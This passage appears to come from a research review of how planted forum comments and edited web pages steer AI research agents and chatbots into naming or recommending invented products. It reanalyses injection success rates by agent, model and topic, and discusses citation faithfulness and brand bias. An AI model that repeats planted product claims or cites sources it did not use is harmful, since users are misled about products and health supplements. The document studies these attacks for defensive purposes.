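A person who used all three agents would see the invented name most often in STORM's reports. Zhang and colleagues call Co-STORM the most susceptible, and it does have the highest conditional rates, but STORM finds the page more often and is only slightly less likely to repeat the name once the page is found. STORM's lead over OmniThink comes about equally from both factors, with an exposure rate 1.33 times as high and a conditional mention rate 1.29 times as high.

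The same arithmetic casts doubt on another of their conclusions, that the bottleneck is exposure and not persuasion. If every Co-STORM run had led to exposure, the mention rate would have risen from 30.7% to 50.6%. If every exposure had led to a mention, it would have risen to 60.6%. The second figure is also higher for the other two agents, so exposures fail to produce a mention more often than runs fail to produce exposure. The conclusion does hold for citations in Co-STORM, where every exposure led to a citation.

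OmniThink seems to resist the injection mainly when it selects text. Only 60.0% of its exposed runs cited the page, against 72.5% for STORM. Dividing the share of exposed runs that named the product by the share that cited the page gives a rough estimate of how often a citation led to a mention, although a report could name the product without citing the page. The ratio is 0.63 for OmniThink, 0.67 for STORM and 0.51 for Co-STORM. Once OmniThink has cited the altered page, it seems to name the product at least as readily as Co-STORM does.

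### What the "38–51%" refers to

The study's best-known figure, 38% to 51%, is the range of the conditional mention rates (37.8% to 50.6%), and Zhang and colleagues present it that way in their introduction. Citations were more frequent, appearing in 60% to 100% of exposed runs and 34% to 61% of all runs. A smaller share of all reports, 22% to 37%, named the entity.

The altered page was cited in 38% to 51% of the reports for which the agent had retrieved it. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey of the field by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), omits the retrieval condition and says that the page was "cited in 38% to 51% of reports". A trade-press article from Search Engine Land, *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend*, includes the condition.

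Even 22% to 37% may overstate the mention rate across all the questions. Zhang and colleagues calculate the overall rates over "assigned" runs, and the published percentages don't fit 176 runs per agent. They fit 127 runs for Co-STORM (77 exposures and 39 mentions), 143 for STORM (109 exposures and 53 mentions) and, less exactly, 122 for OmniThink (about 70 exposures). The most likely explanation is that some questions had no recurring user-generated page to target. If those questions count as failures for the attacker, the mention rates over all 176 runs are about 22% for Co-STORM, 30% for STORM and 15% for OmniThink. These counts are reconstructed from rounded percentages, so they are approximate.

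The study also did not score recommendations separately from mentions, and its published examples include both. One Co-STORM report presented SilverPath, an invented dating app, as the top choice for divorced men over 50. A STORM report on Xfinity said only that some customers had turned to services like CancelEase. Luo and colleagues separately simulated 3,520 research runs and checked which product each report made its top pick. By that stricter standard, they found that ordinary promotional text had almost no effect.

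### Why Co-STORM always cites the page

Co-STORM cited the altered page in every run with exposure. That figure partly reflects how the agent works and how the researchers counted, so it doesn't establish that the model found the injected sentence convincing every time.

Zhang and colleagues count an exposure when the agent retrieves and uses the target page. In Co-STORM, text enters the knowledge base only if an expert cites it, and the report draws on the knowledge base. If a page counts as used once it is in the knowledge base, every exposure is a citation by definition. The results fit this reading, because Co-STORM's exposure and citation rates are identical in every version of the experiment, including those with several target pages. Elsewhere, the researchers explain the 100% figure differently, writing that Co-STORM adds every retrieved snippet to its knowledge base without filtering,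 which would make the citation automatic. Under either explanation, the model doesn't judge whether the sentence deserves a citation.

This also affects the conditional mention rate. If Co-STORM's experts saw the altered snippet in some runs and ignored it, those runs may have been recorded as unexposed. Counting them as exposed would raise the exposure rate and lower the conditional mention rate from 50.6%. The overall mention rate would stay at 30.7%, so it is safer for comparing Co-STORM with the other agents.

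About half of the Co-STORM reports that cited the page never named the product. These reports may have cited the page because of the snippet's original text rather than the planted sentence.

These citation rates also don't carry over to ordinary chatbots. In the runs without added text, Co-STORM cited 1,945 of the 2,200 addresses it retrieved, and STORM cited 4,956 of 5,007. In the logs that Chen and Koudas collected, ChatGPT cited about three of every 26 pages it consulted. STORM's numbers are hard to reconcile, because it cited 99% of its addresses in those clean runs but cited the target page in only 72.5% of exposed runs. Perhaps one count covers the whole reference list and the other covers only the citations in the text.

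### Roadside assistance and cryptocurrency

The conditional mention rate varies more between topics than between agents.

| Topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to AAA roadside assistance | 66.7% | 100.0% | 45.0% |
| Dating apps | 72.7% | 81.8% | 40.0% |
| Brunch in Detroit | 88.9% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Cancelling Comcast | 41.2% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| Comparing two vacuum cleaners | 14.3% | 18.2% | no exposure |
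| Cryptocurrency | 30.0% | 0.0% | 22.2% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model is more likely to promote an unfamiliar name when it fits naturally into the discussion. A small local towing service sounds plausible as an alternative to AAA, but an unknown coin in an investment report invites skepticism. The vacuum cleaner question also fits this idea, since it is about which of two named vacuums is better, and a third product doesn't answer it.

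Skepticism about the name can't fully explain the cryptocurrency results, though. STORM cited the altered page in only 28.6% of exposed runs on that topic, and OmniThink in 22.2%. In most of these runs, both agents dropped the page before they could promote BananaCoin. Only Co-STORM regularly cited the page but left the coin out, and it cites the page regardless of topic.

These percentages also come from very small samples. The cryptocurrency rates are consistent with three mentions in ten exposures for Co-STORM, none in seven for STORM and two in nine for OmniThink. If STORM's true rate were 30%, it would produce no mentions in seven exposures about 8% of the time. The roadside topic had only 11 questions. The contrast between roadside assistance and cryptocurrency is large enough to take seriously, but the samples are too small to rank the agents within a topic.

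Exposure also varied by topic, roughly in line with the amount of forum discussion. The two supplement topics produced almost no exposures because few user-generated pages recurred there. But pages that recurred in earlier runs did not always lead to exposure. One product comparison video had come up for 11 of OmniThink's questions, yet OmniThink's runs with injected text recorded no exposures on the vacuum cleaner topic.

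### Questions about experimental compounds

The researchers studied supplements again, using a larger set of 460 questions from Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take a particular compound. Most of the compounds are peptides sold for research or drugs people take off-label in the hope of living longer, and there is little formal evidence for these uses. A language model rewrote each post as a single question and kept personal details such as existing medications. The injected sentence imitated a user who had been disappointed by one compound and switched to a fictitious one.

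In June 2026, 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported that the moderators of r/biohackers, a large Reddit community, had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies were flooding the forum with promotion to influence AI search.

Exposure occurred in 99 of the 460 runs. The report cited the altered page in 97 of them and named the injected compound in 46. As a product, this is

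21.5% × 46.5% = 10.0%

The conditional mention rate is close to Co-STORM's in the main experiment, but the overall rate is a third as high because the agent rarely received the page. Questions that include a person's own medications and doses probably lead to more varied searches than eleven wordings of one question, so any single page comes up less often.

A rate of 10% may still matter when the subject is what people put into their bodies. One of the published reports shows how a false claim can gain credibility from real data. Co-STORM had found real review statistics showing that 19% of users did not find the original compound as effective. In the altered report, the agent added that some of those users had switched to the injected compound and got better results. No source connected those users to the injected compound. Experienced Wikipedia editors who reviewed STORM's articles for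 Shao and colleagues in 2024 had already complained that it invented links between unrelated facts, a weakness that an injected sentence can exploit without being designed to.

### The model, the commercial agents and the moderators

GPT-4o-mini is a small model and was already old when the study appeared. Co-STORM originally ran on the larger GPT-4o, and Shao and colleagues used GPT-4 to write STORM's final articles. Newer models may well rely less on an unsupported sentence in a snippet.

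In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 newer models search results that contained planted content and counted how often the answer recommended the planted product or service. The rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. It was 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini, a later small model from the maker of GPT-4o-mini. When only the snippet contained the claim and the page itself was neutral, the average rate across all 13 models was 1.2%.

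These figures cannot simply replace those of Zhang and colleagues, because an endorsement is harder to obtain than a mention, the questions came from areas such as health and law, and the neutral page provided some reason to discount the snippet, which the three research agents lacked. But the spread from 0% to 31% within one experiment shows that the choice of model greatly affects the results, and Zhang and colleagues ran their agents on only one model.

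They also did not test a commercial agent end to end. OpenAI and Google run the searches on their own servers, where GeoStorm cannot intervene, and the researchers considered it unethical to post false content on the live web. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed had tested a commercial product from the planted text through to the report. Zhang and colleagues infer from Gemini's citations that it may be as vulnerable as the open-source agents. The citations show that Gemini reads forum threads and videos and returns to the same ones, but how often it would repeat an unfamiliar name from them is unknown.

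The simulation has no moderators, either. On a real forum the comment has to stay up long enough for a search engine to index it, which adds a factor to the equation:

Pr(mention) = Pr(comment survives) × Pr(exposure | comment survives) × Pr(mention | exposure)

GeoStorm in effect sets the first factor to 1, as if moderators removed no planted comments before the search engine indexed them. If they removed half, Co-STORM's 30.7% would fall to about 15%. Nobody has measured the factor's true value for sentences like these. A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has spent 20 years detecting and removing manipulated content. In the same article, Zhang doubted that moderators could tell a planted restaurant tip from a sincere one by its text. A moderator of r/biohackers deleted a thread whose author had asked for advice about cholesterol and later added a link to an app, but the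 thread had already collected a series of comments.

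## What makes a model cite a page

Co-STORM cites nearly everything it retrieves, so we can learn little from its citations about how a model chooses among pages. Commercial chatbots link to only a few of the pages they find. The largest study of those choices is by Chen and Koudas, who sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026. They collected 158,099 answers containing 468,037 citations. Most of the answers were to 651 questions about US home internet, and the rest were to 55 questions about software for architecture, engineering and construction firms, a market of small, little-known vendors.

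On the home internet questions, ChatGPT linked to 2.0 pages per answer and Gemini to 10.1, while Perplexity gave no links in 96% of its answers. All three ran through developer interfaces, and ChatGPT and Gemini used small models (GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite), so the consumer products may behave differently.

The stored answers don't show which pages a system found but didn't cite, so Chen and Koudas replayed the home internet questions 13 times, up to 7 October, and recorded ChatGPT's search queries and the full list of sources each search returned. Gemini's interface gives no ranked list, so the results on rank cover only ChatGPT. Replays also showed that ChatGPT cites only pages it has retrieved, although it can name brands from memory. This was also true of all 2,107 addresses it cited in the software market.

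### Retrieval and page features

Popular websites attract citations for reasons that have nothing to do with any single page, so Chen and Koudas compared each page only with others on the same website. They scored a page by its citations over the 90 days and split the score into three parts:

log₂(1 + citations) = website's level + effect of page features + remainder

Each additional point in the score corresponds to roughly twice as many citations. After accounting for the website's level, 14 page features, such as length, headings and how well the text matches the questions, explained 2.8% of the remaining variation in ChatGPT's citations. Two measures from the replay, how often a search returned the page and how often it ranked in the top five, explained 32% (95% confidence interval 24–42%).

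This contrast is partly inevitable, because a page can't be cited if the search never returns it. Content still matters, because it helps determine what the search returns. A page whose best paragraph matched the questions one standard deviation better than another page's, a typical difference between pages, had 15.5% more citations across the three systems. On the median page, that paragraph was 45% of the way down.

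Much of the advice sold to publishers failed the same test. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. Within the same website they had 3.4% fewer, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The gap across websites appears because the blocks are more common on websites that already get many citations.

The 32% leaves two-thirds of the variation unexplained, partly because of change over time. The replay, run after the main collection, explained 42% of the variation in citations from the last days but only 14% in the first two weeks. In the software market, retrieval explained 30% and page features 10%, but with only 629 pages the difference could be due to chance.

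In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied why systems don't cite some of the pages they retrieve. They paired 949 uncited pages with pages that a system had cited for the same query, and had a language model diagnose the difference. In 65.5% of pairs, the uncited page lacked the information the query called for, as when a page about British tax dates comes up for a question about American ones. In 23.6%, the software could not extract the text properly, or menus and other clutter obscured it. Poor presentation accounted for 5.4%. In the remaining 5.5%, the cause lay outside the page, such as the system preferring a better-known source with the same facts. Human annotators agreed with the model's label in 84% of a sample of 100 pairs, but these are after-the-fact diagnoses, not experimental results.

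### Rank and the order of the sources

ChatGPT's citation rate fell gradually with rank, from 43.8% at the top of its list to 12.2% at ranks 6 to 10 and 3.5% at ranks 11 to 20. Rank alone explained 26.8% of its choices within a list. Adding the page features and the page's match with the question and ChatGPT's queries raised this only to 32.5%.

ChatGPT may favor a page because it comes first or because the search puts better pages first, and these figures don't separate the two explanations. To separate them, Chen and Koudas turned search off, gave the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions, and rotated the order so that every source appeared in every position. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last, a difference of 17.6 points before rounding. Gemini's model cited it in 57% to 59% of answers in every position. Position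 therefore explains only part of ChatGPT's preference for top-ranked pages, because the original rank still predicted citations after the researchers shuffled the sources.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, found that page order had a smaller effect on GPT-5.4, a larger model. They let an agent run its own searches, saved the complete transcripts and picked out 113 pairs of pages that came from the same search and supported the same fact. They then swapped the pages in each pair, left the rest of the transcript unchanged and had the model write the answer again. In the original transcripts, the agent had cited 85.1% of first-ranked pages and 42.8% of fifth-ranked ones. Moving a page above the other in its pair raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points, and a separate test found no effect.

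The two experiments are compatible because swapping places with one rival usually moves a source less than going from last to first among eight. Both imply that most of the steep drop in citations down a results list would remain if the model had no preference for early sources.

Selvam and Ghosh also tested layout by comparing a page with headings and lists to a version in plain paragraphs. The structured version received half a citation more per answer. It was also 4.5 percentage points more likely to be cited at all, but that difference could be due to chance. Layout thus seems to have a clearer effect on how often a model cites a page it is already using than on whether it uses the page. In the same study, when the model wrote an answer again from identical input, 15% of its decisions to cite or not cite a page changed, which is a reason for caution about small differences like these.

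### Reddit threads that ChatGPT reads but does not cite

ChatGPT often retrieved Reddit threads in the replay but seldom linked to them. At equal rank, the odds that it cited a Reddit thread were 0.30 times those for other pages. If an ordinary page ranked first has a 44% chance of being cited, a Reddit thread ranked first has roughly a 19% chance. Pages on internet providers' websites had 1.71 times the odds of being cited that other pages had.

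STORM and Co-STORM did not leave out forums in this way. One reason is that they cite most of the pages they retrieve, while ChatGPT leaves out about nine in ten. The questions also differ. An internet provider's own website is a natural source for its prices, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose questions for which searches tend to return forum threads. The two studies therefore don't show that ChatGPT would rarely cite Reddit on a question about dating apps.

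In the home internet data, Reddit received 13.1% of Gemini's citations but only 2.2% of ChatGPT's. Across the three systems, forum pages received 78% more citations than articles on the same website.

A low citation rate also gives little protection against injected text, because an uncited thread can still influence the answer. The reader would then have no link to trace that influence.

### How a small model decides to cite

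These studies compare a model's inputs with its outputs. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines the computation in between, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers asked it questions with one short answer, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and ran each question twice. In the "clean" run, the prompt included a document with the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." In the "corrupted" run, the document was a sentence of the same form about something else. They instructed the model to add a citation marker only when it used the document.

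After writing "Kampala", the model either opens a square bracket to start a citation or ends the sentence with a period. It gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Van Dort and Heuss measured the tendency to cite as the bracket's logit minus the period's.

They then used activation patching. Activations are the numbers that a model computes layer by layer on the way from its input to its output. The researchers copied the activations of one component from one run into the other and checked how far the tendency to cite moved. Their normalized score expresses this as a fraction of the full gap between the runs:

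Score = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and patching one component into the corrupted run raises it to 1. The score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so that component restores half the tendency to cite. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it restored the behavior completely. The researchers also patched in the other direction to see which components the model needs in order to cite.

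The results suggest that the citation depends on a match between a name in the document and the same name in the question, here "Uganda". An early layer processes the name in the document, and later layers carry the result to the name in the question. Both runs used the same question, yet changing the activations at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Those activations apparently record whether the name has already appeared in the document.

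Several conditions seem to have to hold together for a model to cite a page, and no single component determines the outcome. Disrupting one attention head, a part of the model that moves information between words, removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10% to 30%.

The activations at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive for citing, although they should matter a great deal if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there. When the researchers amplified the components they had identified by a factor of 1.2, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, with a negligible effect on whether its answers were right. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on a shallow match between names and may run alongside the process that produces the answer.

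The evidence for a separate process is incomplete because the experiments did not trace how the model produces the answer. The documents also came in only two kinds, one that named the right entity and gave the answer, and one that did neither, so the model could tell them apart by matching the name alone. A document that names Uganda without giving its capital would better test whether the model checks anything more than the name.

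The results also come from one small model, mostly reading one document at a time. On HotpotQA's multi-document questions, amplifying the same components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. The mechanism therefore partly carries over, but it explains little of how the model cites several sources. A request for a good kettle names a kind of product but no particular one, so it is unclear what the equivalent of "Uganda" would be.

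### Correct and faithful citations

A model can cite a page that supports a claim even though it didn't get the claim from that page. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document was also in the retrieved context and causally affected the statement. For example, a model that knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can state this and then cite a document that supports it. The citation is correct but not faithful, and Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

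Correctness is easier to measure, since a reader can open the page and check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 PhD-level research tasks on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that factual accuracy fell as research agents searched more deeply, while surface measures of citation quality stayed stable.

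Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model's citations are faithful, meaning that they show where its answer came from. They had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for retrieval-augmented answers, answer questions from five documents. They then copied a few words of each answer into a document the model had not cited for them and ran the question again. If the model now cited the altered document for the same words, it was probably matching text rather than citing the source of its answer. This happened in 12% of cases when the altered document was random and 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

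The paper's abstract describes this result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the figure is the rate at which citations followed planted words in a test designed to make them do so. It appears to cover only the 63% to 70% of runs in which the model repeated the original statement, which would make the rate over all runs about 36% to 40%.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found lower rates. They counted every run and subtracted the model's citation rate for the same document without the planted words, which was zero in the main test. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After they added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary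 instead, although the article was still in its context.

| Source of the questions | Citations that followed the planted words |
|---|---|
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% |

The low figure for web text may be the most relevant to chatbots, but the answers on that set were also longer, and the study can't separate the effect of web text from that of answer length. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. Two were statistically indistinguishable from the original, and one followed the planted words slightly more often on the web text.

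Khan and Bhuyan point out that once the words are in the cartoon summary, the document does contain the claim, so a model told to answer from the documents could reasonably cite it. The tests therefore show that a few matching words can attract a citation even when a better source is available. None of these studies measured what share of everyday citations are correct but unfaithful.

Documents can also affect an answer without being cited. *ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example in which a model was asked whether two filmmakers had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the right two documents. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents, one at a time. Removing each of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations, while removing one of the two cited documents had little effect. A check of the citations alone would have found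 nothing wrong. This is a single case, though, and some of the changes may have been slight.

### Author labels and familiar websites

*Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (Abolghasemi, 2026), a doctoral thesis, tested whether a model's citations depend on who is said to have written a document, as well as on its content. GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each received retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer, with labels attributing each document to a human or a language model.

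The clearest comparison used the same human-written documents and changed only their labels. When the relevant document was labeled human-written and the others machine-written, 57.4% of Llama 3's citations on Natural Questions went to the relevant document. With the labels reversed, that share fell to 45.7%. GPT-4's share fell from 69.1% to 65.8%. The share of correct answers changed by less than three points for either model, so the labels affected the citations more than the answers.

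Across all models and test sets, swapping the labels changed the accuracy or completeness of citations by about 3 to 18 points, always in favor of documents labeled as human-written. The bias remained when personal names replaced the word "human", though it was often smaller. These are old models, and the prompt pointed out the labels. Search results are rarely labeled as machine-written, so the effect on ordinary web answers is probably weaker.

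Arbitrary names seem to matter less. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) studied which scholarly papers language models choose to cite, using real abstracts with invented author surnames and assigned years. The models' choices depended on the abstract, not the surname or year. The two findings are compatible because "written by a language model" suggests something about a document's reliability, while an unfamiliar surname suggests almost nothing.

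The name of a well-known website may act as an informative label that makes a model more likely to cite its pages. Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT's model, without search, which websites it would recommend for each question. At equal rank, pages on those websites had 1.60 times the odds of being cited compared with other pages. The model could prefer familiar sources, but well-known websites may also have better pages. If the model does prefer familiar sources, an injected comment might benefit because it appears under the host site's name.

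### What a citation reveals about trust

Models are poor at reporting which information changed their answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven leading models questions along with an answer suggested by the user, and told them to end each reply by naming the information it depended on. A suggestion counted as influential if a model gave that answer when it was suggested, but at most once in four attempts when it wasn't. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

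Models may report the influence of retrieved text more accurately than that of user suggestions. Zhou and colleagues also showed that training can help. After training, four open models scored 85% to 90% on a balanced measure of accuracy for which guessing scores 50%. None of the eleven leading models scored above 66% on user suggestions. An ordinary citation is an even weaker guide to influence, because nobody has asked the model to cite only what changed its answer.

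A citation is weak evidence that a model trusted a page, if trusting a page means letting its contents change the answer. Suppose ChatGPT links to the forum thread about limescale. The link shows that the search returned the thread, and makes it fairly likely that the thread supports the sentence beside the link. It doesn't show that the model needed the thread to write that sentence. It's even weaker evidence that the comment praising Quennby affected the answer, because the link covers the whole page and the model may have used only the advice about vinegar. A missing link wouldn't show that the model had ignored the comment, either.

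A direct way to test whether a comment influenced an answer is to remove the comment and see whether the answer changes. If the comment names an invented brand, a mention of that brand in the answer is almost as good evidence of influence.

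## What makes a model recommend an unfamiliar name

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* uses a benchmark called FORGE (Fake Online Recommendations in Generative Environments) to measure how retrieved pages influence recommendations. The researchers gave twelve models real search results, edited to replace real brands with an invented one. Depending on the model, 13.3% to 73.8% of answers named the invented brand, nearly always as a recommendation.

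### How FORGE works

The benchmark covers 225 kinds of products and services, such as screen protectors, running shoes and barbecue restaurants, divided evenly into 15 categories. For each kind, the researchers wrote a question in Chinese with a request for five recommendations. The questions on restaurants, hotels and other local services were about the city of Shenzhen.

In April 2026, the study ran a live web search for every question and kept the first ten usable pages, leaving out videos and broken pages. It saved these results so that every model read the same evidence.

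The next step was to find the main brand on each page. A language model and a set of rules proposed candidates, and a person made the final choice. When a second person reviewed 300 of the pages, the two reviewers agreed on the exact name 75.3% of the time. They tended to disagree on pages that ranked many brands, where the main brand is unclear.

The researchers replaced every mention of the main brand on each of the three top-ranked pages with the same invented name. They left the web addresses, ranks and remaining text unchanged. For example, three pages praising different makes of kettle would all praise the invented Quennby instead, with the real kettles' specifications and user comments.

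Each model then answered each question once. The benchmark's main measure is the fooled rate:

Fooled rate = answers that name the invented brand / all answers

The software searched only the text that a user would see, not any reasoning the model wrote beforehand. Every run placed the invented name in the model's context, so the fooled rate doesn't include the chance that a planted page would reach the top three in a real search.

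| Model | Fooled rate | Invented brand in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9% | 11% |
| o4-mini | 28.4% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.1% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36.9% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.6% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 25% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.3% | 45% |
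| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | 73.8% | 53% |

The average was 42.7%, or 1,154 of 2,700 answers. With only the first page altered, the highest rate was 27%. Larger models were not reliably safer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

The models rank differently in different experiments. In the tests by Chen, Ren and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product, which is close to the reverse of the result here. Language may be part of the reason. FORGE repeated the test in English with 30 questions per model, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose to 60%, from 22% in the matching Chinese categories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 67% to 47%. A low rate in one test is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe in general.

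### Checking that a mention was a recommendation

The fooled rate would count even an answer that named the invented brand to warn against it. However, of the 1,154 answers that contained the invented name, 1,143 (99.0%) included it in their numbered list of recommendations. It came first in 57% of these answers and among the top three in 84%.

The researchers also searched the text around the name for 36 warning phrases, such as "avoid" and "do not recommend". The search flagged ten answers. They read the eight clearest cases and found no real warnings. One flagged answer had praised a bicycle light for its warning function.

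Two further tests measured how often an invented name appeared by accident. With no web pages, five of 1,680 answers contained one. Four were coincidences in ordinary Chinese text, and the fifth was the nickname of a real backpack. With the unaltered pages, none of 275 answers contained an invented name.

These checks make the fooled rate a good estimate of the recommendation rate, which most experiments on injected text don't provide. The question also asked for a list of five, so any brand on the list counts as recommended. But a place on the list may not mean much, because the ten pages for a question averaged between about 7 and 9.5 different main brands before the change, and a list of five had room for many of them. First place is a stricter test, and the rates on it run from 5% to 53%.

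Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, instead counted an answer as a recommendation if it described the fake brand positively, even with a weak endorsement such as "worth considering". They included only runs in which the agent had seen the brand. Their agents ran their own searches and chose which pages to open, and they endorsed fake brands substantially less often than models that received all the text at once. FORGE's models could not look anything up, so its rates are a better guide to a chatbot that searches once than to an agent that keeps searching.

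### How knowledge of real brands protects an answer

The product category mattered about as much as the model. Averaged over the twelve models, the fooled rate was 81.7% for dining, 60.6% for personal services and 60.0% for dietary supplements, but 30.0% for home appliances and 22.8% for phones and computers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented restaurant in all 15 dining questions but the invented phone or computer brand in only three of 15. The English test produced the same order, with 87% for San Francisco restaurants, 58% for skincare and 43% for smartphones.

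The researchers attribute this pattern to the model prior. To measure it, they asked six open models the same questions without any web pages and collected the five brands each one named. They compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which Zhang and colleagues used for shared pages. Two models that share three of their five kettle brands score 3/7, or 0.43. The researchers averaged this score over all pairs of models and all products in a category. Categories with more agreement had lower fooled rates, with a correlation of r = −0.65 across the 15 categories. Squaring this gives 0.42, so agreement accounts for roughly two-fifths of the variation between categories.

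On this account, models already have strong candidates for the best phone, and an unfamiliar name has to displace them. They have few firm candidates for the best barbecue restaurant in Shenzhen, so the pages determine what they recommend. Hotels are also a local service, but their fooled rate was only 31.7%, perhaps because many belong to well-known chains, which would also fit this account.

A model could also produce a similar pattern without using any prior knowledge, simply by favoring the name with the most pages. In dining, the ten pages had 9.1 different main brands on average, so nearly every real restaurant was the main one on a single page, while the invented restaurant was the main one on three. In phones and computers, the pages had only 6.8 main brands on average, so real brands were more likely to have several pages as well.

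FORGE's statistics are consistent with this reading. For the four models with the necessary data, the number of different brands on a category's pages predicted the fooled rate better (average rank correlation 0.69) than the model's knowledge did (−0.57). A further analysis attributed 53.1% of the link between knowledge and the fooled rate to the number of brands. The two factors are correlated, and 15 categories are too few to separate their effects.

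To isolate the effect of a known name in *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three models lists of ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices, review counts and ingredients. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials.

An invented brand with a slightly better rating overcame this advantage in 64% of head-to-head comparisons. Chu and Hou estimate that a lead of 0.075 stars would give the invented brand an even chance of winning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the invented brand in only 22% of these comparisons, against 83% for Gemini 3 Flash and 92% for GPT-4o-mini. Familiarity mattered mainly as a tiebreaker between otherwise similar products. When the researchers varied product details, list position and brand together, the details explained 82.4% of the variation in rank and the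 brand explained 1.2%.

False claims also led the models to choose the unknown brand when all the specifications were still equal. Invented clinical evidence did so 73.3% of the time, and claims that stock was running out did so only 11.6% of the time. This agrees with *One Shot Dominance*, which found that models adopt false answers more readily when a document cites an authority.

Chu and Hou mostly supplied short product lists, which are simpler than web pages, but their findings make the results in FORGE less surprising. A familiar name helps most when the evidence for each product is equally strong. In FORGE, the evidence favors the invented brand, which gets the praise that three top-ranked pages originally gave to real products.

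### Brands that appear without a cited page

Well-known brands can also appear in an answer without a visible source. Chen and Koudas found that 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands not named in the question had no supporting citation. Some of those names could have come from uncited pages, so the model didn't necessarily recall them all from training.

Their controlled experiments are better evidence that names themselves affect recommendations. They gave sets of five product profiles to the small model behind their ChatGPT data, first with the brand names hidden and then with the names shown. Showing the names lowered the internet provider Spectrum's rate of reaching the top three by 33 percentage points and raised Google Fiber's by 12, so familiarity can hurt a brand as well as help it. In another version, they told the model in the prompt that the names were random and carried no information.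 The same profile still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

The brands a model would already suggest also affect its searches. ChatGPT wrote a brand into its search queries in 67% of cases when the model would have suggested that brand anyway, and in 11% of cases when it would not have. An invented brand rarely gets into queries this way, so it has to appear on pages that the system finds while searching for something else.

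Web pages matter far more for obscure companies than for well-known ones. When ChatGPT's model could not search, it named the architecture and engineering software vendors that Chen and Koudas tracked for only 2% to 16% of questions, compared with 61% to 72% for large internet providers. The odds that an answer named a software vendor were 39.7 times higher if it cited an independent page that named the vendor, compared with 4.2 times higher for the internet providers.

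If a brand appears in 5% of answers when no such page is cited, multiplying its odds by 4.2 raises this to about 18%, while multiplying them by 39.7 raises it to about 68%. The gap was smaller for Gemini, at 17.7 times against 6.3. These are associations, and some of the causation may run the other way, since a system already searching for a vendor will find and cite pages about it. The software data also come from only 55 questions.

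Search also made the answers about obscure vendors more consistent. Chen and Koudas measured the agreement between repeated rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Rankings of the software vendors scored 0.36 without search and 0.59 with it.

FORGE always promotes an unknown brand, but its categories differ in how well the models know the rival brands. In the data from Chen and Koudas, the model's knowledge of the promoted brand itself varies. Both results suggest that a page has the most influence when the model has little other information to rank brands by.

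### Whether reasoning helps

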